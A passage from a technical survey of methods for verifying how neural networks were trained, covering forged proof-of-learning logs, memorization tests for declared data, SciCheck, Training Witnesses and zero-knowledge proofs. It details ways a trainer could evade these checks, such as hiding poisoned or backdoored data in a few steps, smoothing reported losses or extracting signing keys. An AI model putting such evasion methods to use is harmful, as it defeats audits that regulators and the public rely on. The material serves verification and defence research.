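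The tolerance is easier to repair. If the checker scales it to the size of each move, the forged step in the example fails because its error is as large as the move. A rule of this kind stopped every attack known in 2022. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and they concluded that the protocol's security could not be formally proved with the existing theory of how neural networks learn.

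These forgeries contain steps that no training would produce. Making a log for stolen weights in which every step is genuine appears to be much harder. Fang and colleagues tried to steer a new training run towards the stolen weights, first by reordering the training data and then by inventing data, but both attempts failed. Even two honest runs with the same data and settings end with weights that are far apart. For ResNet-20, the distance between them was about 71, while the distance from either model to one with all weights at zero was about 55. Whether knowing the final weights makes it possible to produce a genuine log with less computation is an open question.

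### Proof of training data

A guarantee based on cost may be enough against a thief, who gains little from a forgery that costs as much as training a new model, but not against a developer who has trained on forbidden data and wants to hide it from a regulator. That developer might pay for the training twice. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The check should catch a false account of the data even if the liar spends more than the training cost, up to the limits of feasible computation.

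For this, the logged checkpoints must really come from the declared data. There must also be no second dataset that the developer could find and that would lead to the same weights through honest training. Choi and colleagues address the second requirement by taking away the trainer's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. The trainer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get the random seed:

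$$s = H(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r)$$

A public procedure turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the training data. If the trainer later changes one comma in one document, the seed changes, and so does the position of every document in the run. The trainer also cannot design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix all the data before it knows what the weights will be when each item comes up. An honest trainer can still run several experiments on the same data by changing the number r.

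Choi and colleagues check that the checkpoints match the declared data by measuring memorization, because a model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has never seen. An item's score is the model's average loss on held-out data minus its loss on that item. If the average is 3.20 and the loss on one passage is 3.05, the passage scores 0.15. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, each stretch of data scored highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and the score then slowly faded. Models from the public Pythia series, with up to a billion weights, showed the same pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

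An invented checkpoint shows no such memorization of the data that supposedly produced it. In a simulated forgery, the test detected invented checkpoints using a sample of only 1% of the data. It could also distinguish an honest stretch from one in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests add 1.3% to the computation required for the original run. Their method still requires re-executing suspicious stretches, and repeating one of the 18 stretches of the GPT-2 run would add about another 5.6%.

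Undeclared data is harder to find because the checker has no copy of it to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to single stretches of the run, 50% more web text in one case and 5% computer code in another. The memorization test missed both. But the additions made the weights move unusually far, and repeating the stretch then revealed the mismatch. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would still go undetected, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a developer hiding forbidden data may need to add only a little.

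The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, because the model's own attempts produce much of the data and nobody can hash that data in advance. The memorization effect weakens towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. A trainer could also make small direct edits to the weights, or perhaps hide large changes by misreporting the learning rate. The checker needs access to the data, weights and code, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues present their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim that the tests are provably secure.

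### Can one model have two histories?

A training step uses the average of the slopes from all the examples in a batch. If two examples have slopes of 2 and 4 for some weight, the average is 3. Two other examples with slopes of 1 and 5 also average 3, so they move the weight to the same place. A trainer could therefore try to replace a batch in the log with a different one and leave the checkpoints unchanged, which is called data forging. The training run and its checkpoints are real, and only the record of the data is false.

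Data forging would undermine any claim that a developer never used a particular record. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to prove that her scan is not in its model's training data. The hospital could replace the batches that contain the scan and offer the altered log. It could also falsely claim to have removed the scan's influence by retraining the model without it. If both the true log and the altered one pass the check, passing shows only that the declared data could have produced the model.

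Suliman and colleagues describe a dispute over how real this danger is. Anvith Thudi, who co-wrote the proof-of-learning paper, and his co-authors proved that forging almost always becomes possible if batches can grow without limit. They also built a practical attack that searches the rest of the dataset for replacement batches. The results were close to the true checkpoints but not identical, and earlier work on forging had treated the difference as ordinary rounding error. Teodora Baluta and her co-authors replied that a checker with the original seeds, software and hardware should get no error, so any error is a sign of cheating.

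The 2024 re-evaluation measured both kinds of error. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the largest honest errors had these orders of magnitude:

| Mode | Repeat on the same type of GPU | Repeat on a different type |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with auto-tuning | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The zero error supports Baluta's position only when the checker has the same hardware and software as the trainer. Deterministic mode gave a larger error than normal mode between two different NVIDIA GPUs, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. A checker who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing on one chip could reject an honest trainer who used the other.

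Forged batches usually produced much larger errors. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the three number formats tested, including the standard 32-bit one. In the third, a less precise 16-bit format called bfloat16, it was about 100 times as large. A checker who has measured the honest error on the right hardware can easily detect such forgeries.

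The result is less reassuring for a patient concerned about a single record. When the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16, the forged error was sometimes about the same size as the honest one. In other cases, the error was up to nearly 100,000 times too large, especially early in training, when each example has more influence. In a run of 200 epochs, the scan would come up 200 times, and the hospital would have to replace it successfully every time. But in a run that goes through its data only once, as the GPT-2 run did, the hospital would have to replace only one batch.

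Suliman and colleagues tested the attacks that existed at the time, on models with at most 5.7 million weights, so their measurements do not rule out a better attack and may not apply to large language models. They also studied whether a forgery with no error can exist. For simple networks, they found that infinitely many different batches may give the same gradient. Most of these batches are useless to a forger because they contain impossible data, such as an image with negative brightness. They conjecture that finding a usable batch may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

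The seed rule from Choi and colleagues is a defence that does not depend on the size of the errors. If the hospital removes the scan from its declared dataset, the seed changes and no longer produces the order used in training. The rule works only if the hospital adopted it before training, and it does not reveal a scan that was never declared. SciCheck and Training Witnesses, two systems from 2026, also require the trainer to commit itself before it learns which steps the checker will repeat.

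## SciCheck and Training Witnesses: committing first and checking samples later

In SciCheck and Training Witnesses, both from autumn 2026, the trainer first commits to its checkpoints, and a random draw then selects which training steps to repeat. In SciCheck, a second scientist repeats them. In Training Witnesses, a program on the trainer's own machine repeats them during training and signs the result.

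### How SciCheck works

Finding the best architecture and settings for a model takes trial and error, so Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer experiment freely without keeping records. When a candidate looks promising, the trainer posts a blueprint to a public ledger that fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure for one training run. The trainer then carries out that run, and a verifying scientist trains a reference model under the same blueprint. If the trainer's run fails the check, the trainer can experiment further and post another blueprint. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict.

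The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves each segment's starting weights and optimizer state, list of batches, and final weights. After each epoch, the trainer posts one Merkle root that commits to all of that epoch's segments. A random value generated after the root is posted, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments will be checked. The trainer keeps the saved data for those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk holds little more than one epoch of checkpoints. For one of the test models, this reduced peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes.

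The verifier compares each selected segment with the Merkle root, repeats its 50 steps, and calculates the error as a fraction of the distance the weights moved:

$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w_{\text{end}}\|}{\|\hat{w} - w_{\text{start}}\|}$$

Here ŵ is the weights the verifier computes, and the other two terms are the weights the trainer committed to. Measuring the error relative to how far the weights move avoids the weakness of the fixed tolerance in the original proof-of-learning. If the trainer never computed a segment and recorded the same weights at both ends, the error is 100%. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of the reference run and normally allows ten times the largest error found there.

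SciCheck also includes a statistical judge that needs no checkpoints. For every batch, the trainer reports 15 or 16 statistics about the gradient and weights, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The judge compares these with the verifier's reference run, using a small neural network to look for unusual steps, a second test for gradients that have lost their direction, and a third for stretches copied from one epoch earlier.

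### What the statistics missed

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three small architectures, each in sizes from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One classified particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs in photographs, and one, an autoencoder, learned to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. In the simulated cheating, the trainer reversed the sign of some slopes at every step, trained on partly false data, or stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. The cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the slopes, examples or steps. Including two control experiments, the tests covered 2,700 runs.

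The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of rejected runs that were false with the share of false runs that the system rejected. The score is twice the product of the two shares, divided by their sum. Each test group had 5 false runs and 15 honest ones, so a system that rejected everything would have shares of 0.25 and 1 and a score of 0.40. SciCheck scored 0.966 on the physics classifier, 0.906 on the photograph classifier and 0.976 on the autoencoder. It rejected 4.4% of the honest photograph runs and none of the other honest runs. It rejected every run with reversed slopes or false data, and the only false runs it missed were fabricated ones.

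Re-executing segments accounted for nearly all of this result. Used alone, it matched the full system on two architectures and did slightly better on the photographs, where it scored 0.922. At the original settings, the judge's neural network rejected almost nothing, and the forger had added a little noise to the copied stretches, so the test for copying never rejected a run.

The most useful part of the judge was the test for lost direction, which divides the square of the average slope by the average of the squared slopes. If ten slopes all equal 1, the result is 1. Reversing one of them lowers the average to 0.8 and leaves the squares unchanged, so the result falls to 0.64. Reversing three gives 0.16. Reversing a share s of the slopes multiplies the result by about (1 − 2s)². The test rejects a run whose average result is below 0.4 times the verifier's, so by itself it catches the 30%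 attack but usually misses the 10% one.

No such test can detect a fabricated run, because the forger copies the statistics from genuine training. Nguyen and colleagues tried their neural network and two standard anomaly detectors on pairs of randomly chosen runs, one fabricated and one honest. The fabricated run looked more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A forger could also train one honest run and submit its statistics with a different model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recalculating the statistics in every repeated segment and comparing them with the reported ones, but they have not built this.

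Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because the verifier must train the reference model. For the physics classifier with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6 seconds, of which only 0.38 seconds went to repeating the trainer's segments. Verification does produce a verdict, which retraining alone cannot do because two honest runs end with different weights. But the segment check uses the reference run only to set its tolerance, so a faster way of setting the tolerance would remove most of the verification time.

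### How many segments to check

Suppose the trainer fabricated a share s of the segments. The first random draw picks a genuine segment with probability 1 − s. The verifier never picks the same segment twice, so after a genuine draw slightly fewer genuine ones remain, and the chance for the next draw is slightly below 1 − s. If every fabricated segment fails when repeated, the chance that the run passes k checks is therefore

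$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le (1-s)^k$$

If a tenth of the run is fabricated and the verifier makes 10 checks, this gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so the forger could pass about one time in three. The bound is 5.2% with 28 checks and 4.7% with 29, so a verifier who wants to catch 95% of such runs needs 29 checks. These would have taken between one and four seconds for the models in the tests. The number needed does not depend on the length of the run, so 29 checks are also enough for a run of a million segments if a tenth of them are false.

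Nguyen and colleagues used 10 checks throughout, with these results:

| Share of the run fabricated | Bound with 10 checks | Measured with 10 checks | Bound with 29 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 2–4% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | below 0.001% |

The 49% comes from the photograph classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of this was 30% per run, so it should have happened in 13 or 14 of the 45. If the draws were independent, the probability of an excess this large would be about 1%, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain it.

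The remaining run passed for a different reason. Its forger had stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. When the verifier repeated the segment, the error was 58%, within the 65% tolerance. The bound assumes that a fabricated segment always fails, which is not quite true when the tolerance is so loose.

### Why one altered segment usually escapes

A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only a small part of the run. If one of the photograph classifier's 83 segments is false, a verifier who checks ten at random has a 12% chance of picking it. For the longest runs in the tests, which had about 660 segments, the chance is 1.5%. To reach 95% on the shorter run, the verifier would have to repeat 79 of the 83 segments.

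One bad segment doesn't make later ones fail their checks, because the trainer can compute every later step honestly from the altered weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the same difficulty when a client hires another company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further. For a run of 200 steps with ten checked at random, its formula gives a 5% chance of catching a bad step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

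Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking suspicious steps more often. Their system ranks the steps by how sharply the reported loss changed and how far the weights reportedly moved, then takes most of its sample from the top 15%. They altered five steps of a 100-step run and calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them. When the altered steps used four times the agreed learning rate, the system needed 12 checks, compared with 37 for random draws, and the audit took about half as long. When the altered steps skipped their updates, none ranked in the top 15%, so the system needed 46 checks and the audit took 38% longer than with random draws.

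Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real checker would not have. The company under audit also supplies the loss figures, and it could smooth them to keep a bad step out of the top 15%. Ranking may therefore help against carelessness and crude shortcuts, but a checker should not rely on it against someone hiding a single step.

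### Gaps that SciCheck leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger. At the start of each run, their software drew all the segments to be checked. This made no difference because the simulated cheats ignored the draws, but a real forger would watch them. If the verifier always checks ten segments and reveals the draws epoch by epoch, the tenth may be drawn halfway through training. The trainer then knows that nobody will check the second half and can fabricate all of it.

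The bound holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run. But the trainer would then have to keep every checkpoint until the end, losing the storage savings. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues propose giving every segment the same independent chance of selection. For the photograph classifier, that chance would be 10/83, and the trainer could not use earlier draws to predict later ones. The total number of checks would then vary from run to run.

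The protocol also does not yet check that the segments fit together, so a trainer could commit to segments from an honest run and submit a model from another one. To prevent this, the verifier would only have to compare hashes to check that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

The tolerance is another weak point. On the photograph classifier it ranged from 5% to 84%, because the GPU did not repeat those calculations exactly. A small change to a segment could fit within the wider tolerances. Two other systems from 2026 handle rounding differently. One, by Xia and colleagues, restricts the GPU to deterministic operations and accepts no error. They repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got identical results every time, but the checker needs the same type of GPU and software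 as the trainer. Training the 7-billion-weight model also took 13% to 50% longer.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, instead measured how much the gradients differ when honest users repeat the same training on different GPUs, and set a limit just above those differences. When they reused a limit with other data and hardware, it rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% at most. OVIG is not designed to catch deviations that stay within the limit or attacks on the optimizer state. SciCheck relies on one verifying scientist to follow the rules, whereas OVIG uses a committee and assumes that most of its members are honest.

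Nguyen and colleagues also did not test SciCheck against forgers who design a log to pass re-execution, like those who broke the original proof-of-learning. Their largest model had half a million weights, and they tested each architecture on only one dataset.

Finally, SciCheck does not verify how the trainer chose the blueprint. A trainer could privately try fifty configurations, score each one on the test data, and post the one that scored best. The posted run would be genuine, but its score would be misleading because the best of fifty scores is partly luck.

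### The signed tape in Training Witnesses

In Liu and Sharma's system, the trainer's machine produces a record called a tape, with one entry for every training step. The tape starts with the hash of the initial weights, the hash of the training program f, and a number that the system uses for only one run. Each training step then adds an entry as follows:

1. Before the step, the recording program commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
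2. After the step, it commits to the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these commitments together with a secret value, which gives a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, the program must check the step.
4. To check a step, it runs f again from the old weights and optimizer state and records whether the results match.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one by a hash, and replaces the signing key.

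The trainer commits to each result before the random number exists, so it cannot choose to cheat only on steps that will go unchecked. Changing anything in the entry would give a different number, and the secret value keeps the trainer from trying out alternatives in advance. Replacing the key protects earlier entries from someone who steals the current key, as in Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme.

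The verifier reads through the tape once, without training anything, and checks the signatures, the links and the results of the replays. It also confirms that the finished model is on the tape and that each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, so the trainer cannot combine segments of different runs as in SciCheck.

The verifier does not have to see f either. It can confirm that the replayed steps all used the same program without learning what the program does. A trainer could hide a whole dataset inside an unseen program, so Liu and Sharma limit its size. They take f from the compiled form of the program that the software libraries JAX and PyTorch already prepare for the chip. This compiled form can access only its declared inputs.

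### The weight sketch

Hashing billions of weights after every step would take too long, so the recording program hashes a much smaller summary, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. To make the sketch, the program multiplies the weights in each row of a weight matrix by fixed random numbers and adds the results. If a row's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 and the multipliers are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. If someone then raises the first weight to 0.9, the sum becomes 1.1, which reveals the change.

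A cheat who knows the multipliers can change two weights so that the effects cancel. For example, raising the first weight to 0.8 and lowering the second to 0.2 leaves the sum at 1.0. With l sets of multipliers, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. The program therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight when it checks a step. The more weights a hidden change alters, the more likely the program is to pick one of them.

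The sketch, unlike a hash of the weights, also tolerates small rounding differences if the verifier recalculates it from the finished model on other hardware. The program uses an ordinary hash for the optimizer state and compares the whole state whenever it repeats a step.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Liu and Sharma prove that the protocol is complete and sound. The completeness theorem states that an honest tape always passes. If every step on the tape equals f applied to the step before, and the finished model is on the tape, then

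$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = 1$$

This holds for any f that the trainer declares, including a faulty one.

The soundness theorem has two parts. If all the steps are valid but the submitted model is not on the tape, the chance of acceptance is negligible. If at least k steps are invalid, the chance has an upper limit, which works out as follows, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography:

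$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le \left(1 - p\,\frac{l+1}{W}\right)^k$$

Here p is the share of steps that the program repeats, W is the number of weights in the model, and l is the smallest number of sets of multipliers for any weight matrix.

For most kinds of cheating, the odds of detection are much better than this formula gives. Training on undeclared data normally changes both the sketch and the optimizer state, so the program detects it whenever it repeats the step. If the program repeats 1% of steps, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99 raised to the number of bad steps, which falls below 5% at 299 bad steps. A single bad step has a 99% chance of escaping, so Training Witnesses is no better than SciCheck at finding one altered step.

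The formula describes the worst case, in which someone edits the weights directly and hides the edit from the sketch. Suppose l is 10 and the model has 100 million weights. A hidden edit could then change as few as 11 weights, and the chance of catching it would be about one in 900 million per edited step. The theorem is correct but gives almost no assurance against such an edit.

Liu and Sharma tested whether a hidden edit could do any harm. They tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on chosen texts while leaving the sketch and the model's other behaviour alone. The sketch detected every altered model whose results they report. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method of attack on a small model.

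### Asking whether a text was in the training data

The tape also lets a reader check whether the trainer used a particular text. The recording program slides a window over the training data and hashes the tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model works with) in each position. A reader can hash a passage in the same way and look for a match. A match shows that the passage was in the declared data, for example that a model had seen a test question before the test. If there is no match, the passage was not in the declared data in that form.

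The second answer is only as reliable as the replays. If a trainer used the passage but left it off the tape, the steps that used it would not match their declared batches, but the program would detect this only if it repeated one of those steps. A trainer could also avoid detection by paraphrasing or translating the passage, since the hashes match only exact text.

Liu and Sharma tested these attacks on language models by replacing, adding or removing training sequences while the program repeated 1% of the training steps. The program detected these changes with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. It also detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not do reliably.

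In these tests, the false sequences were spread evenly over the run, which favours the checker. If a trainer plants 250 documents in 250 different steps, the chance that the program repeats none of those steps is 8%. If the trainer puts 50 in each of five steps, the chance rises to 95%. Concentrating the documents might make the attack less effective, but the tests do not show whether it does.

### Overheads, and trust in a hidden program

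Liu and Sharma measured how much the system slows training and increases memory use on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. To save time, the system copies the optimizer state to ordinary memory while the GPU works on the next calculation. To save memory, it recovers the old weights for a replay by subtracting the latest update, instead of storing them. The system works best when the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, as they did here, because some of the extra work can be done during the waits.

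These speeds and the soundness theorem apply to two different versions of the system. In both, the verifier relies on an attestor, a small component on the trainer's machine that holds the secret keys and signs the entries. For the proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic proof ties the attestor to the rest of the recording program. Such proofs are slow, so the version they timed uses white-box cryptography instead. In that version, the attestor is an ordinary program with heavily scrambled code, and they assume the scrambling prevents the trainer from extracting its keys, copying its functions or modifying it.

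This is a strong assumption about a program that runs on the suspect's own computer. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a study of broken protections for chip designs, explains that the attacker in this setting has full access to the software and the machine it runs on. It also describes a 2021 contest in which programmers tried to hide a signing key this way, and attackers broke every entry within two days.

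If a trainer extracted the attestor's keys, it could sign a tape for a run that never happened, and the verifier would accept it. SciCheck avoids this risk because the verifier repeats the segments on a separate machine. Training Witnesses gives up that protection so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation.

Liu and Sharma acknowledge that their system has not had a full professional security audit. They asked Kimi K3, a language model used as a coding agent, to produce a false tape, and it failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence of security, because a company with a valuable model to disguise could employ specialists for months. The recording program also runs in the same Python interpreter as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as a best effort.

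### Making research claims comparable

Liu and Sharma are less concerned with criminals than with their own field, machine learning. They argue that its papers are hard to compare because researchers test new methods against different baselines, under unequal conditions, and sometimes with unreported changes. Suppose one group reports that its new optimizer raises a test score by two points. The gain could come from the optimizer, from better data, or from test questions that ended up in the training set. Another group would have to repeat an expensive training run to find out.

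With a certificate, the second group could check that the declared training took place and search the tape for the test questions. If both groups trained on the same certified data, the difference in scores would be better evidence for the optimizer. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard for this purpose. A trainer streams the tape to the site during the run, and the site checks it and shows which known text collections the data came from. Trainers can also list unverified runs, so the site labels which runs are verified and lets readers judge them.

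The argument is convincing about the training data, but a fair comparison needs more. The leaderboard can certify the questions given to a model and the answers it produced, but it does not verify the scoring. For models that started from existing weights, the certificate covers only the new training, so the test questions could already have influenced those weights. The certificate also does not show whether the group spent as much effort tuning the old optimizer as the new one.

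The soundness proof also assumes that the verifier allows one attempt per registered run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. This stops a trainer from restarting a certified run until the random checks miss the cheating. A group can still train twenty models honestly with different settings, certify each one, and mention only the best in its paper.

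## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware: showing that the declared program ran

Checking a random sample of training steps usually misses a single altered one. A zero-knowledge proof of training can cover every step. The trainer produces a mathematical argument that the whole run followed the declared program, and the checker confirms it without repeating the training or seeing the data. These proofs are still far too slow for large models. Attested hardware is fast. It uses a chip in the trainer's machine to sign a statement about the software the machine loaded, but this fails if somebody extracts the signing key, as researchers did in 2025.

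### How a short proof can cover a long computation

A transcript of every intermediate value would prove that a computation took place, but checking all of it takes as much work as the computation itself. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, explain how to avoid this. The trainer encodes the transcript as a much longer string, so that one mistake changes almost every position. A checker who looks at a few random positions will almost certainly notice the mistake.

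Suppose the transcript is two numbers, 3 and 5. The trainer can encode them as the straight line 3 + 2x, which has height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1. If a cheat changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3 + 3x. The two lines meet only at position 0, so they differ at 999 of the 1,000 positions from 0 to 999. Real systems use more complicated curves. The checker tests whether the heights at the chosen positions obey the program's rules, so it does not need a correct transcript for comparison.

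If the trainer knew the positions in advance, it could prepare answers that fit, so it commits to the encoded transcript first, much as a trainer in SciCheck commits to its segments before the draw. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the trainer also masks its answers with random numbers.

### What a proof of training states

The trainer publishes a program P and three commitments. It then proves that it knows data D, random values r and weights θ for which

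$$c_D = \mathrm{Com}(D), \quad c_r = \mathrm{Com}(r), \quad c_\theta = \mathrm{Com}(\theta), \quad P(D, r) = \theta$$

In words, the data, random values and weights match the published commitments, and running the program on that data with those random values gives exactly those weights. This is strong evidence that the declared program ran correctly, because any altered step that changed the final weights would make the last equation false.

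Proofs of training aim to show that the prover knows a dataset matching the commitment. Proving only that such a dataset exists would mean very little, because a commitment is much shorter than a dataset, so a vast number of possible datasets match it, even though nobody can find two of them. The stronger property is called knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must also be able to produce the data.

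The proof does not show that the data are good. In 2018 Eli Ben-Sasson and his co-authors presented a type of proof called a STARK as a tool for computational integrity, their term for faithful computation. In their example, a police force wants to convince the public that a presidential candidate's DNA profile is not in its forensic database, without revealing the database. A proof can show that the police searched the committed database correctly, but it would still be valid if an officer had deleted the candidate's profile beforehand. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise separates computational integrity from data integrity. If a program fetches a weather report, a certificate can show which website the report came from, but not whether it rained. Similarly, a proof of training can be valid even if D contains mislabelled photographs, pirated novels or poisoned examples.

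Some training also depends on answers that nobody has when the run starts, such as human ratings of a model's output. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no zero-knowledge proof can cover every computation that relies on such outside answers, at least in a standard idealised model of hash functions. If the source signs each answer, proofs become possible for all these computations. The signature would show who gave a rating, though the rater may still have judged badly.

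The trainer also has some freedom in choosing the random values. If r includes the starting weights, the trainer could supply an existing model with a backdoor and call it a random start. If r is only a seed, the trainer could try a thousand seeds and keep the run it likes best. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn that a trainer who picks the seed can bias the model while running the training algorithm correctly. A better rule is to take the seed from a public random value, such as the ledger hash in SciCheck, that appears after the trainer has committed to the data and program.

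A program with a mistake can still have a valid proof, but a checker who can read the program can look for mistakes. If the trainer keeps the program secret and publishes only a commitment to it, the proof shows only that some fixed program ran. To prevent data from being hidden in the program, the checker then needs at least a limit on the program's size, as in Training Witnesses, or on the operations it can contain.

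Finally, the proof covers the committed weights, which may not be the ones in use. Anyone who downloads the model can check its weights against the commitment, but people who use it over the internet would need a further proof with every answer.

### From logistic regression to large language models

Sanjam Garg and his co-authors defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 and built one for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. After each training step, the trainer commits to the new weights and updates a single proof that covers the whole run so far. The trainer therefore doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

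*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run as long as the 78,000-step test run for the original proof-of-learning would take more than two years. The zkLLMPoT system avoids this delay by proving a finished model's score instead of its training.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a system called VeriLoRA needs two to four minutes to prove one LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. Another system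 for LoRA takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step and less than a fifth of a second to verify the proof.

Generating the proof takes the trainer a lot of computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of only 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and the trainer must commit to many of these values. Proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time. When Xia and colleagues tried a model with 13 billion weights on a 40-gigabyte GPU, it ran out of memory.

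### Why most proofs concern a fixed-point copy

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs in ordinary training. Proof systems work in a finite field, which usually means whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. They can't represent fractions directly, so the trainer converts them to fixed-point numbers by multiplying them all by the same scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000, 0.37 becomes 370. GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and need rounding after nearly every operation.

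Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the second rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. The fixed-point version counts in thousandths, so it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 and gets 1,008 in either order. This equals 1.008, which matches neither of the chip's answers.

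Exact arithmetic makes proofs much cheaper because it allows shortcuts. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a method called Freivalds' algorithm can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To test whether the matrix C is the product of A and B, the checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 gives the same two numbers, so C passes. If the 22 in C had been a 23, the first number would have been 65 instead of 63, and C would have failed. For matrices with many thousands of rows, this test takes thousands of times less work than a full multiplication. With floating-point numbers, the two calculations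 round differently, so the test would reject honestly computed results.

The difference between fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic may not matter much when proving a single answer from a finished model. Over a long training run, however, small rounding differences grow, so a fixed-point run and a floating-point run on GPUs can end with different weights. A developer who trained a model in floating point and then proved a fixed-point version of the run would have proved the history of a different model. The developer could train in fixed point from the start, but developers of the largest models do not do this.

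### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a system that would check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. The version covered by their security analysis works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to a private training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
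2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the trainer commits to six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record hashes of the data that pass between machines.
4. After the run, the auditor signs the final entry in the trainer's log and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers to check. The trainer repeats those calculations and proves that they agree with the commitments and the recorded traffic.

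The auditor's sealed seed closes a gap in SciCheck, where a trainer who sees the draws during the run may learn which steps nobody will check. But the trainer must then be able to recover any step after the run. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. Another option is to divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed.

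The taps provide evidence from outside the trainer's computers. Without them, the trainer could make up a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place. They also let the auditor count training steps, because the machines exchange data at every step. But they cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and there is not yet a stable, documented way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model.

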